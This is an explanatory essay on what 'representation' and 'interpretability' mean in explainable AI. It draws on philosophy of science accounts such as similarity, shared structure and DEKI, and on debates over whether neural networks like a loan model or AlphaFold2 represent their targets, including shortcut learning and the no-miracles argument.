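# Representation and interpretability in explainable AI: what the concepts mean and how claims about them are tested

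## What do representation and interpretability mean, and where does explainable AI use them?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways to help people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. XAI researchers often write that a system represents the world, that a pattern inside it represents some object or quantity, or that an explanation represents the system. They also call systems interpretable or opaque, meaning roughly that a person can or can't understand how they work. Philosophers debated representation long before XAI existed, mostly in relation to pictures, maps and scientific models, and their distinctions help to tell these claims apart.

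### Trained models and black boxes

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' yearly income, existing debt, years in their present job, and whether they repaid. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little until the function's outputs come close to the outcomes in the records. The bank then enters a new applicant's details into the trained model, gets back an estimated chance of default, and approves the loan if the estimate is low enough.

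Some trained models are short enough to read. For example, a bank's model might be a points rule that starts at 20, adds one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and approves applicants who score 40 or more. An applicant with an income of £50,000 and debts of £16,000 scores 38, so the bank refuses her. She can see why, and that paying off £1,000 of debt would bring her score to 40. She needs no separate explanation of the decision, although she can't tell from the rule why the bank's records led to those particular numbers.

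A neural network is harder to read. It consists of simple computing units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the unit's output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f is often just "keep the sum if it is positive, otherwise give zero". The number a is the unit's activation. With a weight of 0.5 on income in thousands, a weight of −1 on debt, and b = 0, the applicant above produces an activation of 25 − 16 = 9. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every applicant. The first layer receives the application and the last gives the chance of default. The layers in between (the hidden layers) contain activations to which nobody assigned a meaning.

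Even a small network can have thousands of weights, and the bank can print every one of them. The print-out won't tell the applicant why the bank refused her. People call such a system a black box: they can observe what goes in and what comes out, but they can't follow the route between. (Some black boxes are closed because the owner keeps the workings secret. In this case everything is in plain view and it doesn't help.)

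XAI researchers deal with black boxes largely through post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to describe a model's behaviour after training. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, perhaps +5 for income and −12 for debt. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of the complex one. It can look exactly like the points rule, but the bank doesn't use it to make decisions. A surrogate for a network can therefore be wrong about how the bank scores people, while a points rule that the bank actually uses can't.

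### Three relations that share a name

The bank's system contains three pairs of things between which people say that representation holds.

The trained model represents borrowers, who are people outside the computer with incomes and debts, some of whom will repay. They are the model's target, meaning what it is about. An activation, which is a number in the middle of the network, represents the income on the application that the network is processing. An explanation represents the model, so its target is the network, and it concerns borrowers only indirectly.

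One of these relations can hold while another fails. If an attribution correctly identifies the applicant's postcode as the main reason the network refused her, the explanation is accurate, but the network's prediction may still be wrong because people in her postcode repay as often as anyone else. A bank clerk might instead give her a sensible explanation about debt that holds for borrowers in general but is unrelated to what the network computed. Or an engineer might find a unit whose activation rises and falls with income, although the later layers don't use it. Somebody who complains that the system "misrepresents" has to specify which relation they mean before anyone can check the complaint.

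Interpretability depends on who is doing the interpreting. An engineer may be able to follow a tiny neural network that a loan applicant can't, while both can follow a rule that only requires adding up points. A model can become more accurate about borrowers without becoming easier to understand, and an explanation can be clear but describe the model incorrectly. Beyond this, researchers disagree about what "interpretability" should mean.

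On many philosophical accounts, representation also involves a person, who takes one thing to stand for another. But a person can use a representation without understanding how it works. The bank uses its network to stand for borrowers and acts on the results, but it may not understand any of the network's weights.

### Functional representation, and how the fields use the word

A street map stands for a city, and people consult it from outside. That is relational representation. An activation earns the name, if it does, by carrying information that the system itself uses to do its task, whether or not anyone ever looks at it. That is functional representation. (The philosopher Eamon Duede applies the distinction to deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers.)

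The functional sense can be stronger or weaker. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists talk about states inside brains and machines, and sorted the uses into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data, so every hidden layer of the bank's network represents the application, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This criterion is easy to check but very permissive. Income correlates with postcode and age, so an activation that tracks income will usually track those as well, and at Level 1 it represents all of them. A state also cannot misrepresent anything at Level 1. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering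 her eyes, so that she reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but her internal states meet the Level 1 criterion because they depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's.

Level 2 adds that the information must be potentially useful, which means that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that something downstream could read, or both. Information can meet one of these requirements without the other. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, which is highly relevant, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Researchers therefore often test whether a simple weighted sum of the activity recovers the information. Level 2 also makes sense of misrepresentation, because a system can fail at a task. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. If a brain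 region responds to sockets as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it represents "face or face-like thing", and its response to a socket is never an error. If a researcher supposes that the region's function is to help identify people, the same response is an error. Whether the region misrepresents something therefore depends on what the researcher thinks its function is.

Level 3 requires that the system use the state. Neuroscientists established that an area of the monkey brain represents motion in this sense partly by intervening on it, which changed the monkey's judgements about moving dots. The equivalent test for the bank's network is to alter the activation and see whether the decision changes as it would with a different income.

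Computer scientists use the word "representation" most freely. They commonly work at Level 1, calling any hidden layer a representation of the input, and then ask what makes one representation better than another. Those in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside large models, have moved towards Level 3. Neuroscientists often show that neural activity correlates with a stimulus and then write as though later brain areas use that information. Cognitive scientists want to explain behaviour, and carrying information isn't enough for that. Requiring it also excludes too much, because imagining and planning involve things that aren't present to carry information about. Philosophers tend to be the strictest. Some require a role in behaviour that has a history of selection behind it, and some want representation to distinguish minds from everything else, which Baker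 and colleagues think none of their levels does.

At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues also asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which they publish. Some placed their published work at a lower level than their thinking, and nobody placed it higher. The poll was informal, so it proves little, but it fits researchers' habit of showing a correlation and suggesting a use.

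On this account, no level is better than another, since each serves its own research. That seems right for research. But a bank that tells an applicant "the network refused you because of your income" is claiming that the network used income in its decision, and Level 1 evidence can't support that claim.

For Baker and colleagues, the user of a state is the process or entity that the state feeds into and that performs the task. The user of an activation can therefore be the next layer, so "use" at this level doesn't require a person inside the network. A map does need a person who reads maps, and philosophy of science becomes relevant for representations of this kind.

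### What a relational representation has to do

Philosophers of science ask what makes one thing, such as a scientific model, a representation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out conditions that any answer should meet, and three of them matter most for XAI. There is a direction: the map represents the city, and the city doesn't represent the map. Misrepresentation has to be possible, so that a bad map of the city is still a map of it. And a representation must support surrogative inference, meaning that someone can reason about the map and arrive at claims about the city. (The entry also asks how a model can work when its target doesn't exist, like models of the ether, and why mathematics applies to physical things.)

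A map differs from a label in that people can use it to draw inferences about what it stands for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gabriele Contessa. The London Underground logo stands for the network of trains and tracks, but passengers can't use it to plan a journey. A map of the Underground stands for the same network and lets them work out where to change trains.

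Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a person can make anything represent anything by stipulation, so a salt shaker represents Madagascar as soon as someone says it does. Stipulation explains why the shaker represents Madagascar and not the reverse. But nobody learns about Madagascar by studying the shaker, and the shaker can hardly misrepresent Madagascar when it attributes nothing to it. Callender and Cohen reply that some representations are more useful than others, and that usefulness is a practical matter, separate from whether something represents. Even if they are right, we still need to explain what makes some representations useful, because science and XAI depend on those.

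### Similarity

Perhaps a model represents its target by resembling it. This accounts well for surrogative inference, because if the model and the target share a property, then what holds in the model holds in the target. It doesn't explain as well why representation runs in one direction. Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance normally runs both ways and that everything resembles itself, whereas a sitter doesn't represent her portrait and most things don't represent themselves. Resemblance is also easy to find, because any two objects are alike in some respect.

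Ronald Giere therefore required similarity in relevant respects and to a relevant degree. The positions and velocities of the earth and moon, for instance, are very close to those in a Newtonian model of two particles. This requirement excludes trivial resemblances, but it also makes misrepresentation impossible. If a drawing must be similar to a city in the relevant respects to be a map of it, then a drawing that gets those respects wrong isn't a map of the city at all. Relevant similarity also isn't enough for representation. In a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's, an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trace that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to depict anything, and Putnam concluded that it has not made a picture of him.

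Giere's later formula, "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", adds a person and a purpose. The scientist S hypothesizes that X is like W in certain respects. This hypothesis gives the relation its direction and, because it can be false, allows for misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that X now represents W only because S uses it that way, and that similarity has become a standard for judging whether X is a good representation.

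Similarity is a standard worth having, and Michael Weisberg has tried to make it precise. He lists the attributes and mechanisms of the model and the target, weights them by how much they matter to the user, and compares what the two share with what they don't. A bank that only wants the overall default rate right would put the weight on attributes, while a regulator who asks how debt leads to default would put it on mechanisms. Counting shared features is difficult, as Wendy Parker noted, because a model often has a property that is close to the target's but not the same. Another problem is that a pure similarity score can only penalize deliberate distortions, such as treating a car as a sphere in a vacuum, even though physicists introduce them to make a problem solvable.

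### Shared structure

A stricter proposal explains representation in terms of shared structure. In mathematics, a structure ⟨U, R⟩ is a set of objects of any kind, together with relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic when their objects can be paired one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. On an Underground map, for example, each dot is paired with a station, and "joined by a line" corresponds to "next stop". If the pairing is perfect, a passenger who counts three stops on the map can infer that there are three stops on the railway. The proposal also makes it unsurprising that mathematics helps to describe the world, if mathematics is the study of structures.

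Bas van Fraassen's early work is usually cited for the view that a theory represents through isomorphism. Isomorphism alone doesn't explain the direction of representation because, like similarity, it is symmetrical, and everything is isomorphic to itself. It also doesn't determine what a model represents. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit with a condenser and a coil, so a model of one would automatically be a model of the other. Finally, it makes misrepresentation impossible, because one wrong connection on a map would destroy the isomorphism and therefore the representation.

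Some philosophers require a looser match between a model and its target. Otávio Bueno and Steven French use partial isomorphism, which leaves room for features of the model whose counterparts are unknown, and Andreas Bartels uses homomorphism, which allows parts to go unmatched. This helps when a model omits things, but it is less clear that it helps when a model distorts them. Van Fraassen later took an approach much like Giere's, holding that nothing represents unless somebody uses, makes or takes it to represent, and that shared structure is a condition on representing accurately.

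Bueno and French still think that some structural relation is necessary. They argue that without any similarity or partial isomorphism, the successful use of models "would be nothing short of a miracle". Anjan Chakravartty agrees that accounts based on users and accounts based on resemblance complement each other. Because Bueno and French's argument is about success, it gives good reason to expect some match between an accurate model and its target, but it leaves open whether a failed model needs one to be about its target.

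Structuralists face a further problem that bears directly on machine learning, which is that isomorphism holds between structures, but borrowers are people. One answer, which goes back to Patrick Suppes, is that a model matches a data model, an organised body of measurements such as the bank's table of records. Van Fraassen adds that, for the person using the model, there is no practical difference between representing the phenomenon and representing the data drawn from it. This is hard to accept for loans, because the table has no repayment history for anyone the bank turned away, and a model can match the table very well while being badly wrong about those people.

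### Denotation, interpretation and a key

R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three activities. The user lets the model denote the target, as a name denotes its bearer, demonstrates something within the model by calculation or experiment, and interprets the result as a claim about the target. An analyst using the bank's model takes it to stand for next year's borrowers, computes an average output of 8 per cent, and concludes that about eight in a hundred will default. Denotation runs from the model to the borrowers, and the conclusion about them may be false. Hughes offered this as a way of looking at models rather than as a definition, and he said little about interpretation, the step in which the analyst turns the computed number into a claim about people.

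Roman Frigg and James Nguyen fill that gap with an account called DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Their short book *Scientific Representation* (2022) develops it through the example of a shipbuilder who must choose an engine for the liner SS Monterey and tows a 1:100 model through a tank to find out how much resistance the ship will meet.

Before any target comes in, someone has to turn an object into a model. Nguyen and Frigg define a model as an object together with an interpretation, M = ⟨X, I⟩, where I pairs features of the object with features of the subject under study. For the model ship this is trivial, since its bow counts as a bow. It is less trivial for the machine of pipes and tanks that the economists Phillips and Newlyn built as a model of an economy, where the flow of water counts as the flow of money and a litre as some fixed sum. ("Interpretation"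 here means assigning a meaning, and has little to do with whether a system is interpretable.)

The model then has to denote the target. The wooden hull stands for the Monterey, and the Monterey doesn't stand for the hull.

Exemplification comes next. An object exemplifies a feature when it has the feature and also refers to it. A paint-shop swatch exemplifies royal blue, and although it is rectangular too, it doesn't exemplify being rectangular to a customer choosing a colour. In the towing tank the hull exemplifies its resistance and not its paint. In a travel agent's window it would not exemplify resistance, because nobody there could find out what it was. (Where a model has a feature only under the interpretation, as the Phillips–Newlyn machine has a tax rate, that is good enough.)

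The key converts features of the model into features that the user may ascribe to the target. It would be natural to multiply the model's resistance by 100, and it would be wrong. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude split resistance into friction and the resistance from making waves. The shipbuilder can calculate friction from a formula, so she subtracts it from the total that she measures in the tank, and only the wave-making part R has to carry over from model to ship. For this the two hulls must produce the same pattern of waves, which happens at different speeds V, related to their lengths L by

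V(model) / V(ship) = √( L(model) / L(ship) ).

At a scale of 1:100 the square root is a tenth, so a ship at 10 metres per second corresponds to a model at 1. Wave-making resistance at corresponding speeds then goes with displacement Δ, the quantity of water that each hull pushes aside:

R(ship) = ( Δ(ship) / Δ(model) ) × R(model).

Displacement is a volume, so for hulls of the same shape it grows with the cube of the length. The ship's displacement is therefore about a million times the model's. If the model's wave-making resistance is 0.2 newtons, the ship's is about 200,000 newtons. Multiplying by 100 would have given only 20 newtons.

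Last, the shipbuilder imputes the result to the Monterey, which means she claims that the real ship has that resistance. Whether the claim is true depends on the ship's actual resistance.

DEKI meets all three demands. Denotation supplies the direction, imputation can go wrong, and the key shows how to get from model to target even when the two differ greatly, which similarity and isomorphism had trouble explaining. Its weakness is that it requires a key without specifying one. Nguyen and Frigg leave that to the people who use the model. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have objected that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. The shipbuilder who multiplies by 100 also has a key, so on this account she too represents the ship. An account that allows for misrepresentation has to accept this, but it then needs something more to explain what she did wrong.

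### Starting from inference

Mauricio Suárez makes inference part of his account of representation instead of explaining why a model supports inferences. On his account, A represents B only if A has a "representational force" that leads a competent and informed user to think of B, and allows such a user to draw specific inferences about B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this force with the floppy disk icon in a word processor, which leads people to think of saving a document. No one can reason from the icon's parts to facts about saving, whereas a user can reason from the variables in a predator-prey equation to facts about predators and prey.

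Suárez's account meets the three demands almost by construction. The force points one way, the inferences may have false conclusions, and surrogative inference is one of the two conditions. Contessa objected that the account leaves it a mystery where the inferences come from. Suárez answers that there is nothing deeper to find, because his account is deflationary, like theories on which "true" names no hidden property. He offers necessary conditions without claiming that they are sufficient. Chakravartty's worry about miracles also applies here, since if the inferences keep turning out true, we would like to know why.

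Kareem Khalifa, Millson and Risjord go further than Suárez by saying what makes an inference legitimate. It must answer a relevant question about the target, the user must have interpreted the model's elements in a way that suits the inquiry, the model's values must come from measurements of the target, the result must follow from the model, and nothing else may defeat the inference. DEKI lacks this kind of checklist. Critics suspect that requiring a suitable interpretation reintroduces denotation, but Khalifa, Millson and Risjord deny this.

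The dispute matters in practice to the applicant with the refusal letter, who wants to know which conclusions she may draw from an explanation, such as whether "debt −12" means that paying off the debt would have changed the decision. Under Suárez's two conditions, the explanation represents the network only if it lets competent users draw some specific conclusions about the network, but the conditions don't specify which ones. DEKI gives her a reason to ask for the key, and the checklist contains the other questions she should ask.

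### Representing a target and representing it accurately

Nguyen and Frigg separate the question of what makes something a representation of a target from the question of what makes it an accurate one. Views that tie representation to resemblance alone conflate the two. The first question has to come first, because a thing can't misrepresent a target that it doesn't represent. Suppose the shipbuilder has no plans of the Monterey and tows a barrel instead. When she finally sees the ship, she realises that the barrel was a bad model, but it was still a model of the ship. Similarly, the old "plum pudding" model represents atoms even though it gets their distribution of charge wrong.

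The separation applies to each of the bank's three relations. A surrogate that attributes a refusal to income when the network relied on postcode is a false representation of that network, as long as the bank offers it as an account of the network. If the bank's printer sent out the explanation for a different model by mistake, the fault would be different, because the letter may describe that other model perfectly. An explanation can therefore represent the network and still be inaccurate, so evidence that it represents the network isn't evidence that it is accurate.

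Accuracy also comes in degrees and depends on the purpose, whereas what a representation is about is usually clear. An error of five millimetres is excellent in an architect's model but far too large in a model of a molecule. Navigators still use the Ptolemaic system, which puts the earth at the centre, because it predicts the positions of the stars and planets in the night sky well enough, though it cannot correctly explain why they appear there. Similarly, if the bank's network predicts that eight in a hundred borrowers will default, and eight do, it is accurate enough for setting aside reserves even if it picked out the wrong eight borrowers.

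## Does a trained model represent the part of the world it was trained on?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether the bank's network represents borrowers. One reason to say it does is that the bank acts on the network's predictions about them. A shipbuilder who tows a model hull can say which features of the hull correspond to which features of the ship, but nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in the trained network. Some philosophers think the network as a whole can represent borrowers even if its parts don't represent anything about them. Others think the network is a very good calculating device and that calling it a representation adds nothing.

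### The two ends of the network and the middle

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that these models do represent their targets. When a bank uses a network to assess a loan applicant, it lets the input numbers stand for her income, debts and years in her job, and the output stand for her chance of default. The input and output therefore both denote states of a target, and a wrong output is a false claim about her. This is enough for relational representation, but it leaves open whether a hidden unit stands for anything about her.

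One argument that a trained model represents the world appeals to composition. Engineers often describe an image network as building up its answer, with early layers responding to edges, later ones to shapes, and the last to whole objects. If every layer represents something, then the network seems to represent a dog by representing its ears and legs. But the evidence about layers concerns functional representation. It shows at most that a unit carries information that later layers use, and Duede thinks that people who infer relational representation from this are conflating the two notions. Nor can we infer that the parts of a representation each represent part of its object. The word "dog" stands for dogs, but the letter "d" doesn't stand for part of a dog.

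The argument from distribution is that the content lies in patterns of activation across many units rather than in single units. Networks may well carry information this way. But such a pattern is still only a state of the network, and so far nobody has given a reason to think that it represents an aspect of the target, or that it would keep representing the same aspect if the rest of the input changed.

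Duede draws different conclusions from this in the two versions of the paper. In the March 2023 version, Duede argues that deep learning models are best understood as highly idealised, meaning that they simplify or distort their targets for a purpose. In the March 2025 revision, Duede says instead that their capacity to represent is "largely global", and that we have no good reason to believe that it breaks down into stable, local parts with contents of their own. The later claim seems easier to defend, because modellers normally idealise deliberately, and nobody decided what the hidden layers should leave out.

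Florian Boge is more sceptical about the middle of the network. He compares networks with ordinary mathematical models such as the equation for an oscillation that dies away:

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

A physicist can take X as the position of a weight on a spring, in which case γ concerns friction and ω the frequency of the swing. A chemist can take X as the concentration of a substance, and then γ and ω need new meanings too. Now compare a very small network with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

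h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are the positions of two switches on a staircase, y can be the state of the light. If they are two signatures on a contract, y indicates whether exactly one party has signed. The meaning of the output changes with the meaning of the inputs, but the numbers −1 and −2 in the network have no meaning in either case. Boge concludes that a network's meaning as a model of the data comes entirely from how people conceive of its inputs and outputs.

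Arguably, h₂ does have a meaning here, since it is 1 only when both switches are up. Boge grants something like this for larger networks, where researchers can associate particular units with edges or hues. But he thinks of models as tools that people use, so on his view there is no model inside the network until a scientist constructs one from what she finds there. He and Duede therefore both find content in the network's inputs and outputs but not in its weights. Boge takes this as a reason to regard such models as instruments for prediction that don't explain anything.

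### Networks as toy models

Emily Sullivan thinks much of the scepticism comes from expecting a model to resemble its target. Scientists learn from toy models, which are extremely simple and hardly resemble their targets. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a checkerboard on which each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even when this threshold is low. In real cities, moving house costs money, people can't move into any vacant home they like, and institutions have a lot to do with segregation. Sullivan follows James Nguyen in saying that the model still represents cities, because facts about the board can be translated into true claims about cities. The board always segregates under these rules, which translates into the weaker claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents mildly prefer neighbours of their own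 kind.

Sullivan applies this to a network that classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or not. Its designers shrank every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and turned it into an array of numbers for red, green and blue. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech have argued that changes like these can undermine representation, because the processed image is less like the patient's skin. Sullivan replies that the colour negative of a portrait also looks less like the sitter than the print does. The negative needs a different key, in the terms of DEKI, but anyone who knows how to invert the colours can learn the same things from it.

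This is a good reply to Tamir and Shech, but it concerns the input, which Duede and Boge already agree has content. To interpret what the network does after the input, Sullivan relies on explanation methods to identify which features affected the network's output, and then on a translation from those features to claims about skin. She accepts that the right translation may not be known. We have the translation for Schelling's board because anyone can follow the rules and see why the pieces separate.

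Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, had already argued that when a model fails to give us understanding of a phenomenon, the main reason is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence linking the two, not the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Schelling's model is simple but has the same problem, because it doesn't show that any actual city became segregated for the reason his pieces did. Without evidence for the link, a model offers only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about.

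One example of link uncertainty is a neural network, described in Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, that predicted very accurately which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers also wanted to use it to plan treatment, but it was unsuitable because it classified patients with asthma as low risk. These patients were at low risk because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. The network had learned a real regularity about patients under existing care, but the doctors wanted to know who needed care. So whether the network was accurate depends on whether we take its target to be patients' risk under existing care or their need for care.

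Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that the link matters, but they don't accept that we can do without knowing how the network works inside. Sullivan had compared a network to a subroutine that computes factorials, where you needn't know how it works if you know that it returns n! correctly. Räz and Beisbart point out that we have a short rule that gives the factorial of every n. For a network that reads handwritten digits, we know neither of the two relevant functions in this way. One is the perfect classifier, which assigns the right digit to every image. Even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 image can only be black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection contains only 70,000 labelled images. The other is the function that the network computes, which is too complicated to state or reason with.

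Räz and Beisbart's objection depends on what one means by understanding. They accept that networks can give some grasp of a subject by predicting well and suggesting hypotheses. Explanatory understanding requires something closer to the actual reason why the phenomenon occurs, and they argue that this requires knowing why the network succeeds. They cite an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels. The networks still did well on the training images, which they could only have done by memorising them. With the real labels, networks of the same kind also do well on new images, and theorists can't fully explain the difference.

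Räz and Beisbart seem right about this. In the pneumonia case, finding that the network scored asthma as protective meant learning how the network works, and that finding was also the evidence that the link to treatment was bad. Sullivan does say that how much one needs to know about a model depends on the target and the risks. This means that the two sides disagree less than they suggest, but also that outside checks alone can't always establish the link.

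### Five entitlements

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Phillip Kieval (2026) asks whether a generic network can be a scientific representation. A generic network is an off-the-shelf network that researchers train with few assumptions about the subject. A scientific representation, in his sense, licenses surrogative inferences, which are conclusions about the subject drawn by reasoning about the model.

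Kieval starts with accounts, which he calls substantive, that explain inferences from a model to its target by a relation between the two, such as similarity, shared structure or denotation. To establish the relation, modellers divide the model into parts and interpret each part. This works in a linear model of loans, even one with too many terms for anyone to take in, because each coefficient gives the change in the prediction for, say, each extra £1,000 of debt when everything else stays the same. A weight deep inside a network has no such definite role. The user of a network reasons only that the model yields a result P, and therefore some claim C is true of the target. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference and concludes that substantive accounts must rule out generic networks.

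A model may represent something even if not all of its parts are interpreted, as nobody interprets every plank of a model hull. The shipbuilder interprets a few features of the whole hull, such as its length, displacement and resistance, and the bank does much the same with its network's inputs and output. The main difference is that the shipbuilder has Froude's theory to explain why she can infer the ship's resistance from the model's, while the bank has only a record of past success.

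Kieval then considers deflationary accounts, which tie representation to the practices that justify inferences. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord give the most detailed one, which lists five "entitlements" that a scientific community must secure for an inference to be legitimate. Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant a 12 per cent chance of default.

Derivation is almost automatic, because the network calculates the 12 per cent and the bank reads it off. Relevance depends partly on how much idealisation the bank can tolerate in an answer to its question. For measurement, the bank should be able to defend its choice of records and its way of checking incomes. There must also be no defeaters. If the applicant resembles people whom the bank has always turned away, the lack of repayment records for those people may be one. Finally, characterisation is an appropriate interpretation of the model's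 elements, given what people already know about the target.

Drawing on Sullivan's work, Kieval thinks modellers who use networks can secure relevance by choosing the architecture and data processing, and measurement by choosing the samples and input variables. He doesn't think they secure characterisation, because nobody interprets the elements of the trained network. The account treats all five entitlements as necessary, so a generic network can't support justified surrogative inferences.

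One problem with this diagnosis is that, as Kieval himself explains, measurement and characterisation depend on each other. You can't justify a way of measuring a variable until you have said what the variable is. A bank that has justified its way of measuring income must therefore have interpreted at least one element of its model. Characterisation is missing only for the middle of the network, so the account would have to specify how much of a model its users must interpret.

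A thorough deflationist could drop the checklist. On one reading of Suárez, any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another counts as surrogative inference, so generic networks qualify. Kieval worries that this makes the notion of representation trivial. A sailor who sees the barometer fall and expects a storm would be using a scientific representation of the weather, in the same sense as a meteorologist with a model of the atmosphere. But Kieval also dislikes the stricter reading, because it excludes a large class of successful scientific tools.

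Kieval and Duede disagree partly about what "represent" means. Duede asks whether a network stands for something, while Kieval asks the more demanding question of whether it entitles anyone to draw conclusions. The bank's network can stand for borrowers without giving the bank a good reason to believe its predictions about them.

### Building theory into the architecture

Kieval proposes that knowledge of the subject can enter a network through its architecture, the arrangement of its components and operations. Designers can choose an architecture that makes some functions easier to learn than others. If they base that choice on sound theory, they have some reason to expect the trained network to learn real structure. He calls this indirect characterisation.

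His example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. To describe a shape, the distances between amino acids have to fit together. For any three points A, B and C, the triangle inequality must hold:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, then A can't be more than 11 units from C. A network that estimated each distance separately might give 5, 6 and 20, but no three points in space can be those distances apart. AlphaFold2's designers modified its attention operations, which combine information from different parts of the network's data, so that the estimate for one pair of points takes account of the other two sides of the triangle. We still can't tell what the hidden activations mean, but we know something about what training encouraged the network to learn.

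Kieval claims only that this gives modellers a defeasible warrant, meaning a reason that further evidence could overturn. Even that may be too strong here, because the triangle inequality is true of any three points, not just amino acids. It rules out impossible shapes, but the data must determine which of the possible shapes is right. Kieval also writes that networks function as scientific representations only when they encode theory of this kind, but elsewhere makes the weaker claim that a generic architecture provides less warrant. The weaker claim is more plausible, since a generic network with a long record of success in new conditions surely provides some warrant.

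How many networks would meet Kieval's condition depends on how scientists build them. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that model-building in machine learning is mostly indifferent to the theory of the field, although the models depend on theory in a weak sense. If so, AlphaFold2 meets the condition, but much of what scientists use does not. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, are more optimistic and argue that data can yield theoretically grounded models. On that view, a network might learn the relevant structure without a designer building it in, but its users would still need a way to tell that it had.

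### Is predictive success evidence of accuracy?

The obvious way to tell whether a model represents its target is to check whether its predictions come true. Philosophers' no-miracles argument applies similar reasoning to scientific theories, holding that a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least approximately true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel ask whether the success of systems like AlphaFold2 likewise shows that they accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. They argue that if the standard argument is sound, so is a version for AI, but they don't try to show that the standard argument is sound.

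A simple version of the argument ignores base rates. Let a be the proportion of models in a field that are accurate, and e the proportion of inaccurate models that pass the test anyway. Suppose that accurate models always pass. Then the proportion of successful models that are accurate is

a / (a + e(1 − a)).

If one model in a hundred is accurate and 5 per cent of the inaccurate ones pass, only about 17 per cent of the models that pass are accurate, and the rest pass by luck. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel therefore use a version of the argument that takes into account how often predictions succeed. If a is the share of models that are accurate, e is the share of inaccurate models that pass, and every accurate model passes, then the overall pass rate is s = a + e(1 − a). We can observe s, so if we know e we can calculate a = (s − e)/(1 − e). If half of the models in the field pass and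 e is still 5 per cent, about 47 per cent of all the models are accurate, as are about 95 per cent of those that pass.

If e is 45 per cent and half of the models pass as before, only about 18 per cent of the models that pass are accurate. These numbers are invented, but they show that we need to know how easily an inaccurate model can pass before we can rely on the argument.

A network can often predict well without representing the part of the world it was trained on, because of shortcut learning. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that goes with the right answer in the collected data but not in general. Suppose a bank trains a network to predict defaults using records from two branches, one of them in a town where a factory closed and many people defaulted. If the branches number their forms differently, the network can predict defaults fairly well from the form number.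 The usual test is to try the network on records held back during training. The network passes because those records use the same numbering, but it fails when the bank changes the numbering.

A network can fit the data for the wrong reason even without a stray clue like this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that networks may approximate the functions that describe a system in the data without approximating its underlying regularities. It also explains that a network whose units use the "keep the sum if it is positive" rule divides its possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose such a network receives a time and predicts the position of a pendulum. It can fit the first ten swings as closely as desired with many short straight lines. But it has only finitely many pieces, so once the last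 one begins, the predicted position follows a straight line forever.

Better tests make e smaller. The bank could try its network on another branch or a later year, where form numbers no longer track ability to repay. AlphaFold2 has passed a harder test than most networks. In 2020 the organisers of the CASP competition gave it the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and it predicted many of the structures very accurately. It is unlikely to have got so many right by relying on accidents of its training data. This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 predicts proteins' final shapes accurately, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate about the movements by which they fold, because nobody scored it on those.

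Some researchers also appeal to agreement between networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues observed that different families of models organise data in increasingly similar ways as the models get larger. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" explains this by proposing that the models are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models doesn't by itself show what they represent, or that they represent a unified reality. Two networks trained on the bank's records could agree because both rely on the form number, which is a feature of the bank's stationery.

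## When does something inside a network count as a representation?

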